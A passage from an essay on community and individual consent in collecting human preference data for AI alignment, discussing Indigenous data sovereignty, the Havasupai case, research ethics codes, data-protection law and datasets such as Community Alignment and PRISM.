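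This argument is strong for the chant, because the community already has rules about who may pass it on, but weaker for everyday usage. Every fluent speaker uses the shared grammar to write private letters without asking permission, and an annotator who picks the more natural of two sentences is using the same ability. A commercial dataset of 50,000 such choices may be different from one letter, but it is hard to say at what number the difference begins.

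The argument for community authority that developers accept most readily is that communities have better knowledge. Gattupalli imagines asking a chatbot about land governance. One answer begins by establishing who in the community may speak on the matter. Raters would probably mark it down as evasive and prefer a tidy three-paragraph summary. The essay has no data on this, but the example is plausible. Coyne likewise draws on the philosophical view that people in a given situation can often foresee harms that outsiders would miss.

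A community's superior knowledge gives a developer a reason to listen to it, but doesn't by itself oblige the developer to obey. The developer might get the same knowledge from one well-informed member, and if the community's authority rested only on that knowledge, it would lose that authority whenever it was wrong. Superior knowledge is a stronger argument for letting the community decide whom to ask. The community can usually tell an elder with custody of a ceremony from a confident amateur, which a recruiter on a crowdsourcing platform can't easily do.

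The case for community authority therefore rests mainly on self-determination and joint authorship, which would still apply if a developer were well informed and had taken every precaution. Neither gives a community any say over which of two emails to a landlord a member prefers.

### A sample and a mandate

Coyne's model bases authority on different grounds from these. In this model, annotators gain authority if they are a random or representative sample of the general population and the designers agree to give them that role. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

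Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace representative sampling to the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who proposed it to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. He described a good sample as an "approximate miniature" of the population. One critic thought it dangerous to replace real observation with calculation. Political theory has a similar idea, that representatives stand for others because they resemble them, and randomly chosen juries and citizens' panels put it into practice. People have long disputed how much resemblance matters compared with other sources of political legitimacy.

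A mandate is one of those other sources. A community's institutions authorise particular people to decide something on its behalf, within limits, and can replace them. An iwi's negotiators have authority because the iwi appointed them and can hold them to account, even if they differ from its average member in age or income.

Even a properly drawn random sample can leave a small community with no influence. If a community makes up 0.5% of a country's population, a random pool of 1,000 annotators would include about five of its members. A pool of 40, the size of OpenAI's team for InstructGPT, would have an 82% chance of including none (0.995^40 ≈ 0.82). Coyne allows for giving such groups extra weight, and a developer could deliberately recruit 200 members. The developer would then know much more about what members think, but the community would not have authorised those 200 people to agree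 or refuse on behalf of the rest.

The developer also chooses which characteristics of the population the sample should match. Chasalow and Levy note that no sample can mirror a population on every characteristic. A researcher might balance 200 annotators by age, sex and region without knowing that the community uses clan or ceremonial rank to decide who may speak about the dead.

Coyne would probably treat the chant as a question of offensiveness, which in this scheme requires evidence about community standards. A survey might then show that 60% of members wouldn't mind if a chatbot printed the words. That result could be accurate but irrelevant, because certain families have custody of the chant, and other members' indifference doesn't release those families from it.

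The two accounts also disagree about whose consent matters. For Coyne, the developer has to consent to the annotators' authority. Under OCAP and CARE, a community has authority before any developer takes an interest, and the developer needs the community's permission.

Office-holders with a mandate may still misjudge what their people want, so a council could survey a sample of its members before it signs anything. Some gatherings have neither a mandate nor a representative sample. In August 2022 about 80 people, including Māori community and iwi members, researchers and other stakeholders, met for two days at the University of Waikato to discuss AI. According to Sapignoli and Hudson, their views contributed to the Māori algorithmic sovereignty principles. The participants were not chosen at random, and attendance alone did not make anyone a delegate, so the authority of the principles depends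 on the quality of that discussion and on whether Māori institutions adopt them.

### Decolonial critiques of alignment

Some critics think the usual talk of collecting preferences hides a question of power. Peter and Devlin draw on Michel Foucault's argument that powerful institutions produce knowledge that makes their power seem normal. Alignment lets a few companies choose which parts of online knowledge a model will reproduce and which it will suppress. On this view, a model that demeans a community may still be well aligned with somebody else.

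Varshney (2024) argues in *Decolonial AI Alignment* that colonial rule changed what colonised peoples believed about right and wrong, often on purpose, and that a company does something similar through its models when it treats its own ethics as universally correct. Varshney's alternative draws on the Hindu idea of viśeṣa-dharma, or right conduct that depends on context, and relies on open models, which others can download and retrain. For example, Jacaranda Health took Meta's Llama 2, trained it further on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili, and tuned it to answer questions on health and farming in East Africa.

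A community can retrain an open model without asking anyone's permission, which gives it real control over its own copy. But retraining takes money and skilled staff, and it doesn't change the chatbot that everyone else uses. Varshney wants alignment to include knowledge that the West has excluded, and cites work that treats open sharing as a way to decolonise. This conflicts with data sovereignty when a community wants to restrict its knowledge, such as a chant kept within certain families.

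*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) examines an earlier step, the choice of categories. A developer might ask hundreds of Indigenous annotators whether an answer that discloses a chant is harmful, and faithfully record their disagreement. But the chant may be forbidden to outsiders whether or not disclosing it causes harm, and annotators can't record that on a form that covers only harm. Mushkani calls the general problem "ontological flattening", in which a system turns a contested meaning into a fixed category that the people affected cannot challenge. Mushkani proposes giving them procedural standing, the ability to influence, contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about a system, rather than only a role in supplying its data.

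These critiques explain well why a larger and more varied pool of annotators might not change who has control. They are mostly theoretical and don't show that a model under community control would treat the community better. Sapignoli and Hudson, who are sympathetic, also warn that companies and governments may recognise "Indigenous AI" while leaving the systems beneath it largely unchanged.

### Dissent within communities

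A council that wins authority from a company may not share it with the people the data is about. If most of its members are older men, it may approve rules that women and young people reject. People who have moved to a city or abroad may have no vote, although they could be among the most likely to use a chatbot in their language. Dissenters may lose every election. Money makes these problems worse, because even a relatively small annotation contract would be a large sum for a small council, and a developer has a strong incentive to look for the leader who asks the fewest questions.

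People excluded by a community's membership rules may have no remedy in outside courts. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez challenged a rule of her pueblo, a self-governing Native American community in New Mexico. The rule denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders, but not to the children of men who did. Her children had grown up in the pueblo and spoke its language. The US Supreme Court held that the pueblo was immune from the suit. If an AI developer allowed only formal members to judge a model's answers in that language, people like her children would be left out.

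A second objection is that communities don't have a single view to represent. Zhang and Lu criticise alignment work that treats groups such as "Indigenous communities" as if each had one stable set of preferences, because people within a group differ by class, gender and work. If a reward model is trained on one approved position, the resulting AI could present that position to Māori users as what Māori think. Actual attitudes are harder to summarise. At New Zealand's national kapa haka (Māori performing arts) festival in 2025, the group Angitū performed a haka about AI. Its leader warned of AI's dangers, especially for children, but also said the group had composed part of the haka with ChatGPT.

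The hardest objection to a community veto is that it can stop members from sharing what they know from their own lives. For example, a woman may want to rate a chatbot's advice on domestic violence in her own language, but her council refuses because it thinks the project would shame the community. She then loses the pay and a chance to improve the advice that other women receive. Leaders with something to hide could also use the veto to protect themselves.

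Defenders of community authority can answer much of this by dividing up the decisions. The families with custody of the chant would decide about the chant, a women's organisation would decide about the questions on violence, and the council would negotiate the contract and its general terms. This nested arrangement resembles Coyne's own advice to developers to build separate pipelines for different kinds of judgment. Someone still has to choose which body decides each question, and powerful members are likely to win some of those disputes.

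Keeping records of dissent helps answer the charge of stereotyping. Mushkani considers it acceptable to simplify people's views if the scope is limited, the developer documents the reasons and keeps the known disagreements, and those affected can seek revision or appeal. One of Mushkani's own cases, a project on inclusive public spaces, shows how much can be lost without these safeguards. Participants produced 634 concepts, workshops reduced these to six criteria, and majority votes then turned people's comparisons of images into training targets. Many comparisons ended in a neutral answer, which may have meant that the trade-offs were balanced or that the question was unclear. A community dataset could keep such answers, along with the minority's reasons and a date for review. In a small group, these records need care because a note that both young people on a panel objected would identify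 them.

Individual opt-in means that a council's approval only allows a project to begin, and each member then decides whether to take part. This stops leaders from volunteering other people's judgments, but it doesn't help the woman whom the council has vetoed. A reasonable limit on the veto would let the council control restricted knowledge and the use of the community's name, while members remain free to speak about their own lives. Some cases will involve both restricted knowledge and a member's own life, for instance if her account of the violence includes what happened at a ceremony.

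When a developer deals only with individuals, the decisions also fall to its own researchers or a vendor's managers, whom the community's women and young people did not choose and have no procedure for removing. Dissent within a community is therefore a good reason to demand better community institutions, but it does not adequately justify bypassing them.

### Groups without a recognised institution

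Nested decisions and vetoes require a body that can make them. Dalits, disabled people and scattered migrant communities have many organisations, but none that all members accept as speaking for them.

Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, suggest starting from rules that a group has already written for itself. By a group they mean an online community of a few hundred to a few hundred thousand members with a shared identity and norms. This excludes ChatGPT's users and usually crowdworkers, because crowdwork is short-term and solitary. Two Reddit forums, r/AskHistorians and r/ChangeMyView, have published guidelines for researchers that cover permission to copy posts and expectations of privacy. Zent and colleagues consider such documents a legitimate substitute for early consultation, provided that members can contest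 them or trusted guardians look after them. For harder questions, they recommend discussion in the community's own forums with the organisers' approval.

The approach takes few resources and spares members from explaining themselves to every new research team. But moderators may have written the rules without asking anyone, as Zent and colleagues partly concede. A developer that reads the rules without speaking to members still decides alone what the rules mean. Groups that meet offline, or whose members avoid discussing their identity in public for fear of abuse, may have no written rules to consult.

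Such groups could create a body for a single project. Several Deaf associations might jointly appoint a panel of signers for one dataset, with a fixed term, published minutes and a way for other signers to object. Its mandate would be weaker than a government's, so it would be safer to let the panel refuse the dataset or set conditions on it than to let it define what Deaf people want from AI. Until such a body exists, a developer that interviews 60 signers has evidence about their views, but should not announce that the Deaf community has agreed. The developer also doesn't gain a mandate by appointing the panel itself, since it could choose members who already share its view.

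## Individual consent and collective consent

Even when a community's institutions approve a project, each person who ranks answers must also agree to take part. In ordinary annotation work, individual consent is the only kind anyone asks for.

### What annotators agree to now

NVIDIA has given an unusually full account of its annotators' terms in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a public dataset of about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The vendor Scale AI recruited people to judge general, scientific and coding answers, and another vendor, Translated, recruited fluent speakers of 13 widely used languages. Annotators chose the better of two answers, rated how much better it was, and explained the choice in 10 to 50 words.

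Both vendors completed an ethical review before the work began and obtained every annotator's consent to use the data "for model training". Translated's contracts were in clear language and did not ask annotators to give up their right to legal recourse. Wang and colleagues foresaw no particular risks to annotators because they had filtered out unsafe material.

These are reasonable terms for a job, but they are very broad as consent to later use of the data. Model training could mean training a coding assistant, a companion chatbot or a tool for screening asylum claims. NVIDIA also released the dataset under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, even commercially, so the annotators' judgments may be used to train models at companies they have never heard of. In describing consent, Wang and colleagues mention no way for annotators to accept some uses and refuse others.

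Some projects have a less explicit consent process. *WarBias* (2026) is a dataset for testing whether language models stereotype internally displaced people and veterans. Its documentation treats starting the task as consent to the use of the labels, and annotators saw no separate consent screen. An optional survey asked them whether they, or someone close to them, were displaced or had served in the military.

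Taking part is weak evidence of agreement. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the opportunity. One of them, Sabrina, a volunteer moderator for an online community, knew that her work was being used to train AI, objected to it, and said that continuing the work should not count as consent. A rule that infers consent from participation would have counted her as willing. Another, Fiona, felt well informed when she agreed but later found that she could not withdraw in certain contexts. A few interviews cannot show how common such cases are, and paid annotators may feel differently.

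### When an annotator counts as a research subject

Academic research has a stricter system. Under the federal Common Rule in the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) examines how researchers treat and inform human subjects. The rule covers only institutions that accept federal money or have agreed to follow it, so a company that collects data at its own expense may not need review.

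Even at a university, an annotator may not be a human subject. The rule defines a subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information. The researcher must either interact with the person and use or analyse the results, or handle identifiable private information. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that the word "about" is decisive. A worker who marks the nouns in a sentence supplies information about the sentence. In another of their examples, the information was about the workers themselves, because each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies and the researchers studied how deception varied with age and gender.

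Kaushik and colleagues mainly argue that a task should be classified the same way whether a researcher or a crowdworker performs it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. Otherwise, everyone on a research team who passes information to a colleague would be a human subject, which Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd. Ethics boards differ on what the rule covers. Whittier College's guidance suggests that interviews about things or policies, such as cafeteria menus, may fall outside it, while Loyola University's guidance covers almost any published study in which researchers interact with participants.

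The argument works well for the boiler emails and other projects in which annotators apply the designers' own standards, but less well for value-laden comparisons. If annotators are asked which of two answers about abortion they find more respectful, a researcher can't answer for them, because the answer depends on the annotator's values. A developer that treats its annotators as a sample of public opinion is collecting information about them, and should expect to need a review if the Common Rule applies to it. The review might be brief. A study can be exempt if adults agree in advance to a harmless task and nobody can readily identify them from the records, although an IRB has to confirm that it qualifies.

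The Common Rule may not cover the ranking about the mourning ceremony at all. It protects only living individuals, and an annotator who rejects the answer containing the restricted chant is reporting a community's rule, which is information about the community. A careful board could therefore find that the ranking involves no human subject, even though this is the kind of data a community has most reason to govern.

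Researchers can also avoid review by splitting a study in two. Suppose one team pays 200 members of a religious minority to rank answers, trains a model, and publishes the rankings with anonymous worker numbers, without analysing the workers themselves. A second team, which has never dealt with the workers and does not know their names, downloads the rankings and writes a paper on how tolerant members of the minority are. Kaushik and colleagues show that the two teams may not need approval, although a single team doing all of this in one study would.

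Something similar has already happened. Several groups released question-answering datasets with anonymised worker identifiers, and a different group, Geva and colleagues, then trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. A single team could also use the loophole by filing two separate protocols. Kaushik and colleagues propose extending the rule to the release of data and having boards assess related studies together.

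Of 703 crowdsourcing papers at three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 (about 2%) mentioned an ethics review or an exemption. Others may have had a review without reporting it, and many probably didn't need one under the "about" test, so the figure is poor evidence of rule-breaking. The count also predates RLHF's use as a standard way to train chatbots. For workers who are not research subjects, Kaushik and colleagues would rely on employment and workplace rules. These rules can protect an annotator's pay and safety, but they give the annotator's community no say.

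### The Havasupai case

An annotator can consent only for themselves, and only to uses that someone has explained to them. A dispute over blood samples in Arizona shows what can happen to a community when researchers go beyond both limits.

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people, live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a tribe member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Martin told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested in other topics, though he did not rule them out. She almost immediately prepared a grant application to study schizophrenia among them, and it succeeded.

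The researchers presented a diabetes study to the Tribal Council in March 1990. *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (Burger, 2009) reports the allegation that they met the council several times without revealing any other plans. The council approved the study, and more than 200 people gave blood between 1990 and 1992. The consent form allowed research into the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", but according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, the donors believed the samples were only for diabetes research.

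In November 1991 Markow reported that the donors' genes varied too little to support a genetic explanation for the disease. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the blood. In *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, Kabata (2024) reports that an investigation later found 23 publications based on the blood. Fifteen of them dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. The migration papers discussed how people had reached North America from Asia, which contradicts the Havasupai belief that they originated in the canyon.

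In 2003 Martin, who had thought the project was long over, complained to the university that researchers were using the samples without consent. That March, Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a doctoral student's dissertation defence and asked how the researchers had obtained the donors' permission, but got no clear answer. Martin told the Tribal Council a few days later, and in May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation.

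The tribe and 52 of its members sued in 2004. A trial court dismissed both cases because of defects in the notices of claim. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed that decision in 2008 but did not decide whether the consent was valid. At that stage the court had to view the facts in the plaintiffs' favour, and Markow has denied wrongdoing.

*The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that on 20 April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe who were plaintiffs. In a joint statement, the Havasupai Tribe and Arizona Board of Regents (2010) announced a formal apology and the return of the blood samples, which went to the tribe rather than to the individual plaintiffs. The university also agreed to help the tribe look for outside funding for a clinic and a high school.

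Most Havasupai had not given blood, but papers on the tribe's origins and inbreeding were also about them. Preference data can similarly affect people who did not provide it.

The researchers had obtained both individual and collective consent for the diabetes study. The university's ethics board had approved work on diabetes and schizophrenia, according to the medical review *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. The dispute still arose because the council and the donors had agreed to something narrower than the researchers had in mind, and nobody consulted them again when the purpose changed. Mello and Wolf observe that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to future, unrelated studies.

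Consent to use data "for model training" is at least as broad as consent to research on "behavioral/medical disorders". Stanford Law School's article recommends letting donors choose among any research, diabetes research only, and no research beyond the present study. An annotator could similarly choose among one named model, any model from the same developer, and public release.

### Free, prior and informed consent as a procedure

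Two research codes, neither written for RLHF, contain most of the steps that a feedback project would need. The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022) is the ethics policy of the country's three federal research agencies, and Chapter 9 covers research involving First Nations, Inuit and Métis peoples. The Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS, 2020) publishes a national code for research that affects Australia's Indigenous peoples.

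Suppose a developer wants 6,000 rankings from speakers of a language with 2,000 speakers. The prompts cover everyday letters, family advice and mourning customs, including a chant in the custody of certain families. The developer should approach the community before the vendor advertises any tasks. In its policy, the Government of Canada prefers approval from both formal leaders and customary authorities such as Elders, so the developer would approach the council about the project and those families about the mourning questions. A community may also decide that it has no objection and wants no further involvement.

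The developer then has to explain the project well enough for people to oppose it, accept it or suggest changes. AIATSIS expects an honest exchange about aims, methods, resources, benefits and possible outcomes. For feedback data, this would mean showing the council sample prompts and the rating instructions, naming the companies that will receive the rankings, and explaining that a reward model can retain what it learned from the rankings after they are deleted. The developer should also disclose uses it is only considering, just as the Havasupai council would have needed to hear about the schizophrenia grant.

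Neither code sets a number of days for deliberation. AIATSIS asks that representatives, individual participants and the wider community have enough time to discuss a proposed agreement, and more time whenever the parties review it. If the council meets monthly and wants to hold a public meeting between two council meetings, a decision will take at least a month and probably longer, while the annotation itself might take only six weeks. Annotators must also be free to talk about the work, which rules out the kind of secrecy Anthropic required in 2022.

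The community can refuse the whole project or only part of it. It might accept the letters and the family advice, reject the mourning prompts, and forbid the developer from publishing the rankings or labeling them with the community's name. It shouldn't lose the rest of the contract for refusing one part, because consent given under that pressure would not be free. The parties write down the terms before anyone recruits annotators.

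Consent has to remain valid throughout the project, and AIATSIS says researchers may need to renegotiate it. The Government of Canada's policy generally requires researchers to return to the community before a secondary use that neither the agreement nor the participants' own consent covers. An ethics board must also review any plan to link anonymous datasets if the result could identify a particular community. For rankings, similar triggers would include a new product, a new licensee, a merger with other preference datasets, or prompts that begin to cover ceremonial subjects. The agreement should also specify what happens to existing contributions if someone withdraws, which is much harder to arrange once a model has trained on them.

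### When the community and the individual disagree

Both codes require individual consent as well as the community's. The two answers can combine in four ways.

| Community | Individual | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The developer collects the judgments and uses them only for purposes that both have accepted. |
| Yes | No | The developer collects nothing from this person, who suffers no penalty. The council does not learn who refused. |
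| No | Yes | The developer collects nothing that draws on restricted knowledge or carries the community's name. The person can still do general annotation and speak about their own life. |
| No | No | The developer collects nothing, and does not fill the gap with archive material or a model prompted to imitate a member. |

A community's council and its members may consent to different uses of the same data. Suppose the council allows a developer to train on members' rankings but not to publish them. Forty members agree to take part, and 25 of them would also accept publication. The developer may train on all 40 members' rankings but may not publish any. If the council later allows publication, the developer may publish the rankings of those 25 members but must still withhold those of the other 15.

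When the community agrees and a member doesn't, the main danger is that others will pressure the member to take part. People in a small community often know one another, and a council that has negotiated a contract may want it to succeed. The Government of Canada's policy forbids researchers to pass personal information to community partners without the participant's consent. It also warns that replacing names with codes often fails to hide identities in small communities, so the developer may have to withhold both the list of participants and their answers from these partners.

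Deciding what to do is harder when a member agrees and the community does not. Kabata describes a dispute over a 2010 genetic study of San people in southern Africa. Four San elders, all over 80, consented on video, and the researchers had approval from three universities and from government bodies. A regional San organisation then protested that nobody had asked it. But it was unclear who could speak for people scattered across several countries, and later research found that San in South Africa made such decisions without consulting the San Council. In 2017, that council helped produce a research code that requires community approval, although the council's remit covers only South Africa.

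The Government of Canada's policy gives community members some protection against their leaders. Indigenous people may join a study for their own reasons, without local community engagement, if the research is unlikely to affect their community's welfare. Researchers may also critically examine the conduct of Indigenous governments without the usual engagement with leaders. The policy cites Sisters in Spirit, a project of the Native Women's Association of Canada, which interviewed the families of missing and murdered women and asked whether public institutions had protected them.

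This helps the woman whose council won't let her rate a chatbot's advice on domestic violence. The policy lists women who have suffered abuse among the people researchers should not exclude. It also warns that secret research can increase the risk to vulnerable participants, and that some projects should not go ahead. If the council refuses, a developer shouldn't quietly recruit her through a crowdsourcing platform.

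### Research codes and data-protection law

The Canadian and Australian codes apply to situations that closely resemble human feedback collection. Under the Government of Canada's policy, researchers must seek community engagement if they recruit participants by Indigenous identity, ask about traditional knowledge, or use Indigenous identity as a variable in analysis. All three conditions could apply to a project that hires First Nations annotators to improve a model's answers about First Nations. A general project that happens to include a few Indigenous annotators would not need community engagement, so developers would not have to ask everyone about their ancestry.

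AIATSIS goes further than the Canadian policy by requiring a group's informed consent whenever research involves the group's collective rights, interests or knowledge. The Canadian policy requires researchers to seek engagement with the community, which can range from sharing information to joint leadership, and an ethics board can waive this requirement for good reason. Canadian communities have no general right to block publication, but if they disagree with the researchers, the researchers must either let them give their own view or report the disagreement accurately.

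Companies can avoid many of these requirements. The Canadian policy binds only institutions that receive money from the three agencies. AIATSIS intends its code to cover private-sector research too, but compliance is compulsory only for organisations that have adopted the code and for research done under AIATSIS's auspices or funded by it or by Australia's two main research councils. A developer that buys rankings with its own money can also say that it is building a product, not doing research.

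Data-protection law binds companies, but it gives rights to individuals. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person. When a company relies on consent, that consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Asking for consent to "model training" alone might not be specific enough. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and a company may instead rely on a contract or its legitimate interests.

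The law provides much less protection for a community's interest in data that no longer identifies any individual. A file of rankings without names may fall outside the GDPR even if it still identifies the community. *WarBias*, for example, did not include a formal data protection impact analysis, on the grounds that its dataset contained no personal data. Displaced people may still have an interest in how others define and label stereotypes about them. AIATSIS, by contrast, warns against assuming that non-identifiable data carries little or no risk.

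Privacy law can also restrict a community's control. Under the possession principle in OCAP, a First Nation would hold its members' rankings, but some members might not want their council to read what they think about religion or family violence. The Government of Canada's policy supports joint ownership of data and community access to it, subject to privacy legislation. A council that wants to see identifiable answers therefore needs its members' permission, and the developer should ask for it during recruitment.

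*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes collective consent for online data in general. It argues that nobody can reasonably stay fully informed and keep making consent decisions, and that data collection can also cause collective harms. Instead, people would decide together in a consent assembly. This might suit groups with no institution of their own, such as people who use a chatbot in a migrant language, but it is still only a proposal.

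### Cost, delay and paternalism

Collective consent is expensive. According to the Government of Canada's policy, relationships and agreements take substantial time and money on both sides, and researchers should include the community's costs in their budgets. In a small community, the same few people may have to review a proposal and help run the project. A developer may decide to leave out a language with 2,000 speakers because of these costs. Wang and colleagues covered only widely used languages even though they didn't have to negotiate with communities, and an extra cost would make smaller languages even less attractive.

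A community could reduce the burden of negotiation by writing one standard agreement for several developers, and developers could negotiate only over data that draws on the community's knowledge or bears its name. Inadequate consent causes problems too. In the Havasupai case, an outside investigator produced a 152-page report with 319 exhibits, and the dispute lasted seven years after the tribe discovered what had happened. Lawyers for some of the donors wrote that many of their clients had become afraid to visit the health clinic or give blood for their own treatment.

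Delay is harder to deal with. If a council deliberates for four months, the developer may replace the model in the meantime. The council could instead approve a purpose, such as chatbots that give family advice, for one company and for two years. This would save time, but the broader the purpose, the closer the agreement comes to the open-ended consent that caused the trouble in Arizona. Communities will probably have to accept some delay in exchange for control, and developers that want the data will have to start earlier.

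Critics say collective consent is paternalistic because it treats adults as unable to decide for themselves. Some arguments for collective consent invite this criticism. Kabata cites a scholar who argued that the four San elders could not be expected to understand genomics, and that the researchers should have protected them by also asking the San Council. If poor understanding was the problem, explaining the research better in the elders' own language would have been more respectful.

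AIATSIS has a better answer, because its code starts from Indigenous peoples' authority as rights holders rather than any supposed weakness of individual members. Similarly, a co-owner of a house may fully understand a sale and still need the other owners' signatures. This answer covers only what members hold in common, such as the mourning chant, so a council that claimed control over a member's private opinions would still be open to the charge.

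## Anonymity, payment and quality checks in crowdsourced annotation

Even when a council and its members both agree to a project, ordinary annotation methods can leave the council little to govern. Platforms hide annotators' names, tell them to judge alone, pay them by the hour or task, and remove those who fail quality checks. Each practice has good reasons behind it, but each makes some part of community authority harder to exercise.

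Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a useful test case because Meta wanted to record values that other datasets miss and published its methods in detail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it.

### Community Alignment and PRISM

The project began with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited them to be nationally representative. Each participant saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers selected three of the answers, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one from the middle. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

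The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise autonomy and tolerance. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular-rational and self-expressive, and these answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

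The 41% figure leaves out all cases where people chose the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, so counting them would have skewed the scores. Still, many people seem fairly content with what models already write, although they may have liked the default's style more than its values.

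Annotators can choose only among the answers they see. If a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one. If all four of a model's replies are secular, nobody can record a preference for a religious one. For the survey's prompts, asking a model the same question four times produced at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking it for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Meta used that method for the dataset.

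In 2025, Meta hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries through a vendor. They made 233,319 comparisons, some on prepared prompts and some on prompts they wrote themselves. Despite the dataset's name, they took part as individuals. An outside advisory group reviewed the plans, but Zhang and colleagues mention no council, language board or similar body that approved the collection on a community's behalf.

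Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had already tried to widen participation and to learn more about each participant. They used the crowdsourcing platform Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described their values, ethnicity and religion in their own words. They then talked with some of 21 models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and scored the answers.

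| | Community Alignment | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3,603 | 1,500 |
| Comparisons | 233,319 | 27,172 |
| Share not in English | 66% | 1% |
| Typical (median) comparisons per annotator | 67 | 19 |
| Pay per hour | $28–90 | £9 |
| Written feedback | Reasons for 44% of comparisons | Comments on each conversation |

Small communities are hard to find in either dataset. Meta created subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but its ethnic categories were broad. Only 0.3% of the 703 Brazilian annotators, or about two people, were Indigenous. The American categories did not list Native Americans separately. In France the categories were immigrant and non-immigrant, and in Italy they were Italian and foreign national, partly because official data on ethnicity is scarce. A Breton or Sardinian speaker would be counted with the majority.

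Older people were also scarce, with those aged 55 and over making up only 4% of the Indian sample. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In many communities, older people are the ones others would ask about protocol.

### Anonymity

Meta told annotators to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details so that the data "cannot be traced back to any individual". This protection is important for someone who criticises a religion or describes a divorce. PRISM links each participant's detailed profile to a pseudonym, a code that stands in for their name. Kirk and colleagues forbid users of the dataset from identifying participants, but acknowledge that privacy risks remain.

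Anonymity also removes the link a community needs to find and govern its data. A council that wants to check whether members' rankings contain restricted words, or whether a company has used them beyond the agreed purpose, has to be able to tell which rows came from its members. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's early public dataset cannot be broken down even by annotator. Community Alignment can be, but its two Indigenous annotators in Brazil may belong to different peoples, and neither people could tell from the ethnic label which rows came from its members.

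Detailed profiles can reveal harms that anonymous totals would hide. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When they drew all 100 from white Americans, the American population appeared to do better on average than with a representative sample of 100, but non-white people did worse. They could detect this only because they had recorded participants' ethnicity.

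Such profiles are risky for a small community, however. Suppose a language has 3,000 speakers, and a dataset records each annotator's region (five options), age band (six), gender (two) and education (four). That gives 5 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 240 possible profiles, or an average of 12.5 speakers per profile. Real populations are uneven, so some profiles would fit only one person. If the dataset also recorded religion in five categories, the average would fall to 2.5.

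Annotators are even easier to identify if an outsider knows who took part. If 60 speakers are spread at random across 240 equally common profiles, about 78% of them will be the only annotator with their profile ((239/240)^59 ≈ 0.78). A neighbour who knows that the local teacher was an annotator could then use her profile to find everything she wrote about her marriage.

Less detailed profiles protect the teacher but can hide the community. If the dataset keeps only country and age band, no one can tell the 3,000 speakers from millions of their compatriots. If it keeps only language, the 60 annotators' profiles look alike and the community can find its data, but so can anyone else, including a company that wants to imitate the community's speech. Whatever the profile omits, an annotator can still identify herself in her written reasons, for example by mentioning that her uncle leads a ceremony.

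### Personal opinion only

Meta's instructions began with the rule "Personal Opinion Only". Annotators were to rely on their own preferences, not on what the company or others might value, and to avoid the influence of news, social media and other sources of information.

The rule has advantages. Annotators often put what they take to be the client's norms ahead of their own, and the rule tells them not to. It also keeps judgments independent, because 50 people who have all asked the same elder may just be repeating that elder's opinion. And it allows members to disagree with their leaders.

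But it also rules out consultation. Suppose the annotator comparing the two answers about the mourning ceremony finds the restricted chant beautiful and wouldn't mind seeing it in print. If she follows the instructions honestly, she picks the answer with the chant. The dataset then accurately records her taste, but a developer could easily mistake this for evidence of what her community permits.

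This conflict was likely to arise because Meta asked annotators to talk to the model about something important to them, such as religion or family. Meta itself chose the prepared prompts, which Llama drafted under instructions to avoid subjects including politics, physical health and human rights. These prompts provide the best evidence of disagreement because many of them were each judged by at least ten people. A community that controlled the collection might have included prompts about land rights or health care.

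A simple remedy would be to ask annotators both which answer they prefer and which answer the community's rules allow. Including the option "I would need to ask someone" would show the developer which cases need a decision from someone else.

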